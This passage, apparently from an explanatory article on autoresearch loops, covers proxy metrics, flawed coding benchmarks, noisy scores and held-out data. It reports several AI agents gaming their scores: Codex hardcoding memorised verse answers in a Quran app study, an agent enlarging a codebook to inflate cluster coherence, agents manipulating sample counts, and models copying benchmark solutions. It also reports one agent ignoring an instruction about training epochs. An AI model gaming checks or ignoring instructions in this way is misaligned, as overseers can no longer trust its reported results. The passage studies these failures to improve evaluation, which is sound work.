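Amazon faced most of these choices at once. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the data-mining conference ICDM, describes twelve weeks of using autoresearch on the company's book recommendations. Separate teams built two systems, one to find related books and one to sort books into clusters, and ran more than 220 experiments in total.

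The first system gives each book an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, so that books with similar buyers end up close together. Its score is Recall@6. For each book a customer bought, a script finds the six nearest books and checks whether they include the customer's next purchase. Six is roughly the number of recommendations a customer sees at once. An experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

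Engineers spent four working weeks reaching a Recall@6 of 3.79% by hand. The loop averaged 6.18% over 11 purchase dates, 1.63 times the hand-tuned result. On its best date it reached 6.90%, or 1.82 times the hand-tuned result, but the average is the better guide to how the system would perform on another day.

A single agent writing the training code stalled at 1.10 times the hand-tuned result. The team then added an agent that repaired each script before it ran, and another that suggested a new direction when progress stopped. The best result rose to 1.45 times and then to 1.82. Because the team added these agents one at a time during the campaign, some of the later gains may come from running more experiments.

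Recall@6 also did not measure coverage, the share of books included in the index. The hand-built index contained only the books recorded as bought with another book, about 17% of the total. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed the gap and used the remaining books' text to place them in the index, which increased coverage by a factor of 5.8. The score did not reward this change, because increasing coverage tends to lower recall. According to Chandran and colleagues, the agent noticed the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data.

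The second system gives each book a sequence of codes, somewhat like a library shelf mark. Books that share a first code form a broad cluster, and those that also share a second code form a narrower one inside it. To score the result, the team measured how similar the embeddings of the books in a cluster were, on average, at each of the first three levels. Calling these averages L₁, L₂ and L₃, they defined:

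$$\text{weighted coherence} = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

The first level has half the weight because books most often match on their first code. The third has the least because clusters at that depth break up quickly. The team kept these weights fixed in every run.

The agent found it could raise coherence by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. Three levels allow a million clusters with 100 codes per level and a billion with 1,000, far more than the few million books to be sorted. Books in a small cluster tend to be more alike, so the score rises as clusters shrink. At the deeper levels, they shrank to single books, leaving no similar books in the cluster to suggest. Different weights would not have prevented this, because all three terms reward similarity and none rewards having enough books in a cluster.

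The team responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of whether the clusters were usable. They now had three criteria: coherence, genre purity (roughly, whether a cluster sticks to one genre) and median cluster size. None of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments in total, met all three at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict is structural, since splitting a cluster makes its books more alike but leaves fewer of them together. That is plausible, but the runs don't prove it, because the agent was still optimising a single target and the other measures were only reported. The result was still useful because it persuaded the researcher in charge to stop tuning the model and fix the clusters in a separate step afterwards.

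Coherence rose from 0.348 for the hand-tuned version to 0.735, a factor of 2.1. That ratio is hard to interpret because assigning books at random already scores 0.26. Enlarging the codebook was one of the changes behind the first big jump, to 0.691, so part of the gain may be the effect the guardrails were meant to prevent. The final improvement came after a person decided to combine purchase data with data about the books' contents.

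The team reduced the problem by reporting several metrics to the agent, explaining in its instructions why each one mattered to the people using the clusters, and having someone check the results between runs. The written explanations had limits, since the agent still tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times despite an instruction not to. It also never asked whether coherence was the right thing to maximise. Chandran and colleagues call this "metric fixation" and consider it unsolved.

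The study lists metric fixation as not applicable to the first system because it had only one target. That seems too generous, since a single score can also be the wrong one, and the missing 83% of books suggests that this one was at least incomplete. Both scores are also proxies computed from past data. Amazon had begun trials with customers, but the study reports no evidence yet that either system sells more books or helps people find them.

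### Tests that err in both directions

In software, the hard limit is usually a set of tests. Tests that are too strict reject good candidates, and tests that are too lenient accept bad ones. OpenAI found both faults when it audited two widely used coding benchmarks in 2026.

The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests taken from that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Those roughly 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI had not audited the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*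 page, which now labels the benchmark as flawed, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the task description. The developers of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests covered all three, but the task description included only one.

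OpenAI also found that the leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. It recommended that developers stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and use SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on July 8, less than five months after making it, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the estimate that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. AI agents supervised by researchers found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found them in 249 (34.1%).

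Many of these tests were again too strict, or enforced requirements that the task never stated. Others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if about 30% were broken, they must have passed some of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain this, or the models may have known or guessed the details that strict tests demanded. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

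OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. Developers wrote each test in a project's history to check one particular change, and they had no reason to allow for other ways of making that change.

A research loop that relies on a project's existing tests has the same problem. Lenient tests do more harm there, because later candidates build on whatever passes. Before starting the loop, a team can look for both faults by running the tests on several correct solutions written in different ways and on several deliberately incomplete ones. Even good tests leave out much of what maintainers consider when deciding whether to merge a change, including whether the code is readable.

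### Asking for simpler code

To keep code readable, Autoresearch's program.md tells the agent that a small gain isn't worth keeping if it makes the code much more complicated. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* has a similar "Simplicity Criterion", which tells the agent to reject "small gains with large complexity" and to keep simpler code that performs equally well.

"Small" and "large" are not defined numerically, so the agent that wrote the change also decides whether it is too complicated to keep. The acceptance rule is therefore not fully mechanical, and two sessions could make different decisions about the same code and score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a narrower rule, under which the agent prefers the simpler of two equally good solutions. Simplicity then never outweighs a better score, but the rule will rarely apply if the score has many decimal places, because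 two candidates will almost never tie.

Whether agents follow this kind of advice depends a lot on the model. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had four models write and extend Python programs. In one condition, the agent received a general reminder after each change to keep its functions simple and readable. In another, the reminder also listed the functions it had just changed whose cyclomatic complexity was above 6. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so a function with no branches scores 1 and each simple yes-or-no decision adds 1.

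The researchers then measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions scoring above 10, with each function weighted by its complexity times the square root of its length in lines. On SlopCodeBench, where the agent has to keep extending its own program, the reminder alone reduced erosion for all four models. It removed nearly all of the erosion for Claude Haiku 5.5, leaving 0.046. The other three models still had between 0.43 and 0.70, and adding the measurements removed almost all of that. On Commit0, where agents rebuild existing libraries, the reminder alone helped only two of the four models.

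Simpler code didn't come with a detectable change in how many hidden tests the programs passed. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a drop of several percentage points, and one analysis found a small drop on SlopCodeBench when agents received feedback on both complexity and test coverage.

Measured complexity is itself a proxy, and an agent can lower it without simplifying the program. A function with 11 decisions scores 12. If the agent splits it into two functions with six and five decisions, they score 7 and 6, and erosion drops from 100% to zero although the program still contains the same 11 decisions. The reminder included an explicit warning against pointless splitting. But when Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, three of the models kept only 8–18% of their improvement on SlopCodeBench and 3–46% on Commit0.

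Splitting a function can still make it easier to read. The researchers manually reviewed 20 of the largest reductions, and in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into separately testable parts with meaningful names. The complexity score did not distinguish those 17 from the other three.

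## Setting the margin by which a change must win

Running the same code again can change a score in the second decimal place, even when the score is reported to six. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, tested this on a language model with 163 million parameters. Thomas had tried several changes to the training recipe and compared each model's test loss with the baseline's 3.692. Limiting the size of the weight updates lowered the loss by 0.014, and adding bias terms to the attention layers lowered it by 0.023. When Thomas retrained the baseline with only the random seed changed, one new seed lowered the loss by 0.018 and another by 0.038.

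The original seed was the worst of the three, so Thomas had been comparing every change with an unlucky baseline. A research loop that keeps any improvement would have accepted both new seeds.

The seed affects both the starting weights and the randomness during training. When Thomas varied all the randomness, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0155. It was 0.0121 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0087 when only the randomness during training did. These figures are rough because each comes from three runs.

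Fixing the seed doesn't always make a score repeatable. Thomas reran the baseline with its original seed on another machine more than a month later and got exactly the same weights. But Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT model, found that rerunning a recipe with the same seed still changed the loss slightly, because GPU calculations are not always deterministic. Autoresearch's scores also depend on the speed of the machine. Programs that involve no training have noisy scores too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, rescored finished programs without changing them and put the measurement uncertainty of a single run's score at about 1.5 points.

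### Measuring the noise before the loop starts

The simplest way to measure the noise is to run the unchanged code several times and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. The runs should vary everything that may vary during the loop, including the machine. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats these runs as the control condition, because they give the results "produced by doing nothing at all". In that project, the variation from training was about twice the benchmark's sampling error, so an error bar based only on the number of test questions would have been much too small.

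Three runs are too few to estimate the noise, because the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about half. With ten runs, it is typically off by about a quarter. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) measured the noise in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers, running on a Mac mini. Across twenty runs with the data order varied, the standard deviation was 0.0185 bits per byte (95% confidence interval 0.0141 to 0.0270).

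They also tested a change that could not help, renaming a variable from t_start to t_begin in three lines of code. When they compared one run of each version and set no minimum margin, they accepted the new name in 8 of 20 comparisons. When they used three runs of each version and required a gain of at least 0.0309, they accepted it in none of six comparisons.

The noise can also change during the loop. The unchanged recipe's standard deviation was 0.0111 in one set of ten runs, but it rose to 0.1119 when Zanolini and Le halved both the batch size and the depth setting. If a team set its margin at twice the original recipe's noise, or 0.0222, a useless change that raised the standard deviation to 0.1119 would pass about 42% of the time. A candidate that looks much better should therefore be run a few times to see how much its score varies.

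### The change from seed 42 to seed 137

The best-known false acceptance of this kind is on autoresearch's launch chart. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that the last "Kept Improvement" on the chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". The new seed gave a lower error, so the agent followed its rule by keeping it.

The run with the new seed did produce a slightly better model, but the seed didn't improve the training recipe, and its advantage could disappear as soon as anything else in the code changed. Karpathy noted that seed 137 did not help in a later overnight session. That session also didn't reproduce the benefit of a 5% warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training. Anyone reading the list of accepted changes would have had less reason to doubt the warm-up, because it looked like a much more sensible improvement than a new seed.

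### The best of many useless changes

The more candidates a loop tries, the better the luckiest one looks. Suppose *n* candidates have no effect at all, and the measured gain of each is normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and φ(x) the height of its curve there. The chance that all *n* gains are below x times *s* is Φ(x) to the power *n*, so the expected gain of the best one is:

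$$E[\text{best gain}] = s \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

If measurement noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the best of 10 useless changes would look about 1.54*s* better than the incumbent on average, and the best of 100 would look about 2.51*s* better. With *s* at 0.005 bits per byte, the best of 100 would look about 0.0125 better.

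*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives a possible example of a lead due partly to luck, from a search for reward functions, the formulas used to score a learning agent's behavior. The best candidate from an evolutionary search scored 0.707, and the best from a random search scored 0.610. On fresh seeds, all three evolutionary finalists dropped, by 0.096 to 0.179, while the three random-search finalists improved. Random search now appeared better, by 0.632 to 0.596. Luck in the original scores would explain the drops but not the rises, which may be due to the different sets of seeds.

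A measured gain can be corrected for luck if one knows roughly how much real changes vary. Suppose the true effects of the agent's proposals are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation *t*, and the measurement noise is normal and independent of them. Then:

$$\text{expected true gain} = \text{observed gain} \times \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose *t* is 0.002, *s* is 0.005 and a candidate scores 0.005 higher than the incumbent. The fraction is 4/29, or 0.14, so the expected true gain is 0.0007. This assumes that the incumbent's average score is known precisely. If that score also comes from a single run, the variance of the noise doubles and the estimate falls to 0.0004. Under these assumptions, the formula works just as well for the best of 100 candidates as for a candidate tested alone.

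A loop can estimate *t* from its own log, by subtracting *s*² from the variance of the measured gains and taking the square root. The assumption that effects average zero is harder to defend. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and tested every rewrite on 600 separate questions. After the first round, only 4–39% of rewrites helped, and the average effect was negative in every setting. If the average effect is *m*, the estimate becomes:

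$$\text{expected true gain} = m + (\text{observed gain} - m) \times \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

If *m* is −0.002 in the example above, a candidate that looks 0.005 better will probably make the model about 0.001 worse. It would have to look more than 0.0125 better for us to expect a real improvement.

Hu and Tang also compared the measured advantage of each round's best rewrite over the round's average with its true advantage. When 16 questions decided the winner, the true advantage was between 1% and 51% of the measured one. A version of the formula that allows for shared errors predicted these ratios fairly well, but it was too optimistic where a few rewrites did severe damage, because the normal distribution underestimates how often such extreme effects occur.

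### When the incumbent was lucky

Autoresearch compares each candidate's score with the score the incumbent got when the loop accepted it, so the recorded score can only improve. If luck raised that score, a later candidate can be better than the incumbent and still be rejected.

Suppose the best of 100 useless changes has become the incumbent, with a recorded score 0.0125 above its true score. The agent then finds a change with a true gain of 0.005. With noise of 0.005, the new change has only about a 7% chance of beating that recorded score.

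Sundial's *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026), a log from a company that makes AI agents, records experiments by an agent that rented a cloud GPU for each one. On March 14, a run with a longer warm-up lowered the record error by 0.0008, to 1.0387. But the GPU was unusually fast that day and completed 1,560 training steps instead of about 1,340. The agent then rejected more than 40 candidates in a row.

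One rejected change had no effect because the agent had increased a setting from 5 to 6 when the code had only five values to use. This accidental rerun of the incumbent scored 1.0492, about 0.01 worse than the incumbent's recorded score. At least 20 of the other rejected candidates had beaten 1.0492. Some may have been improvements, but about half of all useless changes would also beat a typical run of the incumbent, and the loop had no method for distinguishing the two. The agent marked one candidate as promising because it had done better than expected for the speed of its GPU, but still rejected it.

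In the log, the agent also explains many rejections as discoveries about the model. For example, it concluded that one setting was "optimal" after a different value scored 0.0006 worse. It also tried seed 137, which scored 1.054.

Rerunning the incumbent on the same machine as the candidate removes the effect of an old lucky score, but it makes a minimum margin more important. If a loop tries 100 useless changes and keeps the incumbent's old score, each change must beat all previous runs, which becomes less likely as the loop goes on, and the loop accepts only about four. If it reruns the incumbent each time and accepts any gain, it accepts about 50. The lucky old score acted as an unintended margin. Hu and Tang found signs of this in their own loops, where gains over a previously selected incumbent were less exaggerated than their model predicted for fresh comparisons.

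### What each remedy costs

The table compares several rules on a hypothetical night when 97 of 100 candidates are useless and the other three have a true gain of 2*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single run. The last column shows how each rule would treat a smaller gain.

| Rule | Extra runs | Useless changes kept (of 97) | Chance of keeping a gain of 2*s* | Chance of keeping a gain of *s* |
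|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any improvement | 0 | 49 | 98% | 84% |
| Require a gain of 2*s* | 0 | 2 | 50% | 16% |
| Run every candidate with three seeds | 200 | 2 | 93% | 39% |
| Run the incumbent beside every candidate, with the same seed | 100 | 2 | 99% | 59% |
| Run apparent winners three more times | 54 | 0.4 | 78% | 20% |
| Give apparent winners up to two more runs, stopping at the first poor one | 22 | 0.4 | 60% | 13% |

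The three-seed and shared-seed rules require a gain of two standard errors. An apparent winner is a candidate whose first run is at least *s* better than the incumbent. The fifth rule then requires the average of the three new runs to show a gain of two standard errors, leaving out the first run because it was selected partly by luck. The last rule requires every run to be at least *s* better.

At autoresearch's speed of twelve runs an hour, 200 extra runs take nearly 17 hours and 54 take four and a half. The table's figures for every rule except the shared-seed rule assume that the incumbent's average score is already known. Measuring that average takes about ten runs at the start and several more for each new incumbent.

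A shared seed helps only if it affects both versions in the same way. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 between their scores. With no correlation, the chance of keeping a gain of 2*s* would drop from 99% to 28%, because the comparison would include the noise of two separate runs. A change to the model's shape can remove this correlation, since the same seed then produces different starting weights. The gain may also depend on that particular seed, so the winner still needs to be run with other seeds. If the machine is stable, the loop can store the incumbent's score for each seed and avoid most of the 100 extra runs.

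In 62 of about 100 runs in Prime Intellect's experiment, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on the estimate in its instructions, which was slightly too large. In 42, the agent also found that the noise was much smaller between test runs with the same seed, and several agents redesigned their tests to take advantage of this. The stronger models used one test run to screen an idea, three if the result was borderline, and eight when the gain seemed worth confirming. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one bad test run.

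To claim a record, an agent had to run its recipe on eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, rather than the nominal target of 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that an agent would pass this test by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had manipulated the number of samples to pass.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which describes a research loop for spacecraft control, also retests only apparent winners. The loop first measures the noise of a fixed baseline. It then reruns its best result on new seeds and accepts it only if the gain is at least twice that noise and every run meets the safety limit. Afterwards it undoes the agent's edits one at a time to see which matter, adding a second seed when the first is inconclusive.

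A sequential test checks the evidence after each measurement and stops once it is strong enough. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies this idea to answers scored as right or wrong. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same questions, and the test ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of its current total on the candidate at each remaining question. The total grows by 50% if the candidate was right and halves if the incumbent was. The loop accepts the candidate if the total reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 such candidates could still produce up to five false acceptances on average.

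ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that were revising their own instructions. In one test, where one large improvement was available, a loop that kept any apparent improvement accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In another test, with no real improvement to find, the simple loop accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none. The loop's changes reduced the weakest model's accuracy by 4.9 points.

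Strict rules don't always give a better final result, though. Over complete runs, none of the rules Hu and Tang tested beat keeping every change that improved the score. On one task, using a conventional significance test lost 7.4 points of improvement with one model and 12.3 with another. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared acceptance rules over 30 runs. Taking the best-scoring candidate improved accuracy by 7.04 points on average, even though some of the accepted changes were not real improvements. A rule modelled on PACE gained 6.45 points, and a Bonferroni-style rule, which becomes stricter as the number of tests grows, gained only 2.35.

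The lax rules may have done well in some runs because large improvements were still available, and missing one of those would have been worse than keeping a few useless changes. A loop could start with a small margin and raise it as real improvements become rarer, although none of these studies tested that schedule.

Repeating runs also leaves less time to test new ideas. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave language-model agents 60 noisy measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. Retesting the leading candidates reduced the loss from choosing one that had scored well by chance, but left fewer measurements for finding better ones. The study found that the agents divided their measurements badly between retesting and searching.

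### Gains of 0.001 to 0.005

Many of the gains reported in autoresearch are small. The seven changes that *AutoScientists* accepted after its starting point lowered the error by an average of 0.0024 bits per byte. Whether a gain of that size can be trusted depends on the set-up, because measurements of training noise from 2026 differ enormously.

The New Guard, a blog, describes 127 autoresearch experiments on a laptop. After dozens of them, the agent ran the same code with another seed and estimated the noise at ±0.005. About 60 of its experiments had scored within that range of the baseline, and it wrote that much of its earlier analysis was "reading tea leaves in noise". It still kept a change that had lowered the error by 0.003. A later improvement was easier to trust because it lowered the error by 0.0139 in total. It came from shortening the stretch of text that most layers could look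 back over.

Other projects report noise in loss per token, which can be converted to bits per byte by assuming about four bytes per token. Thomas's 0.0155 becomes roughly 0.006. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a perplexity of 13.85 for a model with 5.5 million parameters trained on five seeds. The standard deviation was 0.046, or about 0.001 bits per byte. Prime Intellect's margin implies noise of only about 0.0005.

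Scores on the Mac mini were much noisier, at 0.0163 over Zanolini and Le's 40 runs. Its model completed about 20 training steps in five minutes, compared with around 3,000 for Prime Intellect's. That may explain much of the difference, though Zanolini and Le did not test longer runs. Thomas's training runs took more than three hours, and their scores were still far noisier than Prime Intellect's, so a long run doesn't guarantee a precise score.

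*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, gives a formula for how many pairs of runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ with a conventional 5% significance test, the number of pairs is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here *V* is the variance of the difference between two runs, which is 2*s*² if their noise is independent. The table gives the number of runs each version needs, with a minimum of two, assuming the laptop's ±0.005 is a standard deviation.

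| Set-up | Noise of one run | To detect 0.001 | To detect 0.003 | To detect 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, eight GPUs | 0.0005 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The New Guard, laptop | 0.005 | 393 | 44 | 16 |
| Zanolini and Le, Mac mini | 0.0163 | 4,171 | 464 | 167 |

On the laptop or the Mac mini, a gain of 0.001 to 0.005 in a single run is therefore almost no evidence of improvement, and confirming the smallest gains would take longer than finding them. On Prime Intellect's set-up, a handful of runs is enough to confirm them. Using the same seed for both runs in a pair could make small gains practical to confirm on noisier machines too. If it reduced the standard deviation of the difference to 0.001, eight pairs of runs would be enough to detect a gain of 0.001.

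Another option is to test small changes together. If ten changes each gain 0.002 and their effects add up, the combined gain of 0.02 would be clear on the laptop after two runs of each version. Karpathy did something similar when moving about 20 changes at once to a larger model. A combined test can't show which changes helped, so some useless ones may remain. Removing the changes that add complexity and checking that the combined score doesn't get noticeably worse takes far fewer runs than proving that each change helps.

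## Keeping the scoring data out of the agent's reach

Retesting a candidate averages out luck in training, such as a favourable seed, but not luck in the examples used for scoring. Suppose an agent is improving a speech program that a script scores on 258 recordings. The agent adds a rule that fixes three of those recordings but would break just as many that the script never uses. Every retest shows the same gain, so the loop keeps the rule. After 20 rules like this, the program fits the 258 recordings better but is no better on new ones. This is called overfitting, and trying many candidates on the same sample is enough to cause it, even if nobody intends it.

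The usual protection is to keep some data away from the agent. A feedback set is the data whose scores guide the loop, and a held-out set is data that the agent neither sees nor receives feedback from while the loop is running. How people use the data determines which kind of set it is, whatever they call it. Autoresearch's validation text is a feedback set because each score on it affects what the agent keeps and tries next, even though no model is supposed to train on it. Autoresearch has no held-out set. A held-out set becomes a feedback set once someone sends the agent back to work because of a poor result on it.

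### Memorised answers in a Quran app

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* describes a loop run without a held-out set. The task came from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Users recite to a bot, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. A program then has to decide which verses the text contains and which words belong to each, and reject recordings that aren't recitation.

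The researchers had 258 recordings from real users, four of which were not recitation. The score was the sum of the error rates for identifying the verses, dividing the text between them, and rejecting the recordings that weren't recitation. A perfect program scores 0, and one that rejects everything scores 2.

In the first study, the researchers ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.5), three times each. Each run started with a program that rejected everything and could last for 30 experiments or an hour. All six runs produced the same general method, which standardises the spelling, uses short sequences of words to find the right chapter, and aligns the text with the verses.

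After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, with scores of 0.026–0.044 against Claude's 0.062–0.088. Claude stopped at about that point and refused to write special cases for single recordings. Codex continued for up to 30 experiments and finished with a mean score of 0.0071, against Claude's 0.0783.

Codex got much of that lead by memorising answers. Its three programs had 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers written into the code, while Claude's had none. One of Codex's rules matched the garbled transcript of a single recording and returned its verse. The scoring script made this easy by printing the correct verses whenever the program got a recording wrong, and the instructions didn't forbid using them.

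A score better than the answer key's is a good reason to read a program's code. Two of the Codex programs had such scores, 0.0061 and 0.0050 (lower is better). The correct answers scored about 0.008 when the researchers submitted them, because two of the labels were inconsistent with the labelling rules.

### The second study

The researchers then split the data into a feedback set of 151 recordings and a held-out set of 107, and removed the correct verses from the failure report. They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers would not transfer to it, and gave each run a fresh copy of the project. After each run, the researchers scored the final program on the held-out set themselves.

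| Run | Feedback set | Held-out set | Held-out set, verse errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

This time Codex hardcoded no verse numbers. The average gap between the feedback score and the held-out score was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. The researchers had predicted a much larger gap for Codex, but one recording accounts for most of the difference. The second Codex program failed to reject one of the held-out recordings that weren't recitation, and because there were only two of these, the mistake added 0.5 to the total. Without it, Codex's average gap would have been 0.065.

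On the main task, identifying and dividing verses, Codex did better on new recordings than Claude, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, and its three runs were more consistent. The researchers had expected the opposite after the first study, in which Codex had memorised answers when it could. They concluded that its last improvements on the feedback set were wasted effort but did no harm, though earlier effort probably helped. In less controlled runs with two other tools, Cursor and Antigravity, agents that ran more experiments again tended to do better on new recordings.

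A held-out set does not protect against wrong labels, but both agents flagged the same recording in the feedback set as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it. People reviewed the label, agreed and corrected it.

The team put the best program into the app and kept the old one as an automatic fallback. On the held-out set, the new program scored 0.079, against 0.760 for the old one, which the team had built by hand over several months. This tenfold improvement is partly due to the same two rare recordings, because the old program failed to reject one of them. On verse errors alone, the improvement is about threefold (0.26 to 0.079). The team also chose the winner by looking at the held-out scores, so part of its lead over the other agents' programs may be luck. However, the old program had one advantage in the comparison, because the team had tuned it on about 20 of the same recordings.

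With three runs per agent, even a complete separation between the two agents only just reaches the 5% significance level. The study also covers only one task and can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. Removing the answers from the failure report took away an easy way to get them, and telling the agents about the held-out set gave them a reason not to look for the answers elsewhere. Testing these explanations would require runs that differ in only one of the four changes.

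### What an agent can learn from scores alone

An agent can overfit without ever seeing an answer, because each score reveals a little about the answers used to compute it. How much this matters depends on whether the agent uses earlier scores to design later candidates.

If someone writes *k* candidates before seeing any scores, and a script then scores them on *n* examples, the largest scoring error is of order √(log *k* / *n*), so going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes little difference. But if each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach order √(*k* / *n*), which grows much faster with *k*. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove this in *The Ladder* with a simple attack on a competition leaderboard.

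In the attack, the hidden answers are all yes or no. The attacker submits *k* lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each example. The kept lists are right slightly more often than chance on the scored examples, and voting combines these small advantages. On any other examples, the vote is no better than chance.

For large *n*, the expected scores are approximately:

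$$\text{best single list} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E_k}{2\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{majority vote} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

Here *E*ₖ is the expected largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution (2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000), and Φ is the normal distribution function from the discussion of useless changes. The table gives results for three sizes of feedback set, all with a true accuracy of 50%.

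| Examples scored | Best of 100 lists | Best of 1,000 lists | Vote after 100 lists | Vote after 1,000 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 258 | 58% | 60% | 64% | 87% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 53% | 54% | 61% |
| 21 million | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first row is the size of the Quran dataset, and the second is the size Blum and Hardt used in a simulation of the attack. The third is roughly the number of tokens used to compute autoresearch's validation score, a number that matches the default in nanochat's *base eval* script. Even after 1,000 lists, the vote on 21 million examples would beat chance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

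The comparison is rough, because bits per byte isn't a yes-or-no score and neighbouring tokens are not independent. But even if the validation text were equivalent to only 100,000 independent examples, the vote after 1,000 lists would still score just 52%. Autoresearch is therefore fairly safe from this kind of slow leak. The answers are also hard to hardcode, because 21 million tokens do not fit in a 630-line script, whereas 39 verse numbers fit in a few lines. The more realistic danger is that a training script could read the validation text, which is on the same machine as the agent, and train the model on it.

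### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, a leaderboard that reveals less. It reports a new score only if a candidate beats the best reported score by more than a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the best reported score. Suppose the best reported error is 0.20 and the margin is 0.01. Candidates with errors of 0.195 and 0.212 both get the reply 0.20, so the agent can't tell which was better. A candidate with an error of 0.184 gets the reply 0.18.

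Since errors lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 allows only about 100 new scores, however many candidates the agent submits. This limits how much the agent can learn about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is at most of order (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3). This bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, *k*. Because of the cube root, though, it shrinks more slowly with the size of the dataset, *n*, than the error for candidates written in advance.

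A second version sets the margin from the data by comparing the two candidates' errors example by example and requiring a gain of one standard error. Blum and Hardt simulated the voting attack against this version with 4,000 labels. Its scores were off by no more than chance would produce among random guesses, while an ordinary leaderboard's scores were badly biased. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original.

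Requiring a minimum gain already gives a research loop part of this protection, because small lucky gains don't change the incumbent. But the agent usually still sees every score, including those of rejected candidates, and can use them to design the next candidate. The loop has to hide those scores to get the rest of the protection.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, went further and told agents only whether each candidate had improved on the best so far. They tested this with Claude-based research agents on eight datasets, covering images, language modelling, census data and other tasks. On held-out data, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Knowing exactly how much a change helped seems to have added little to knowing whether it helped.

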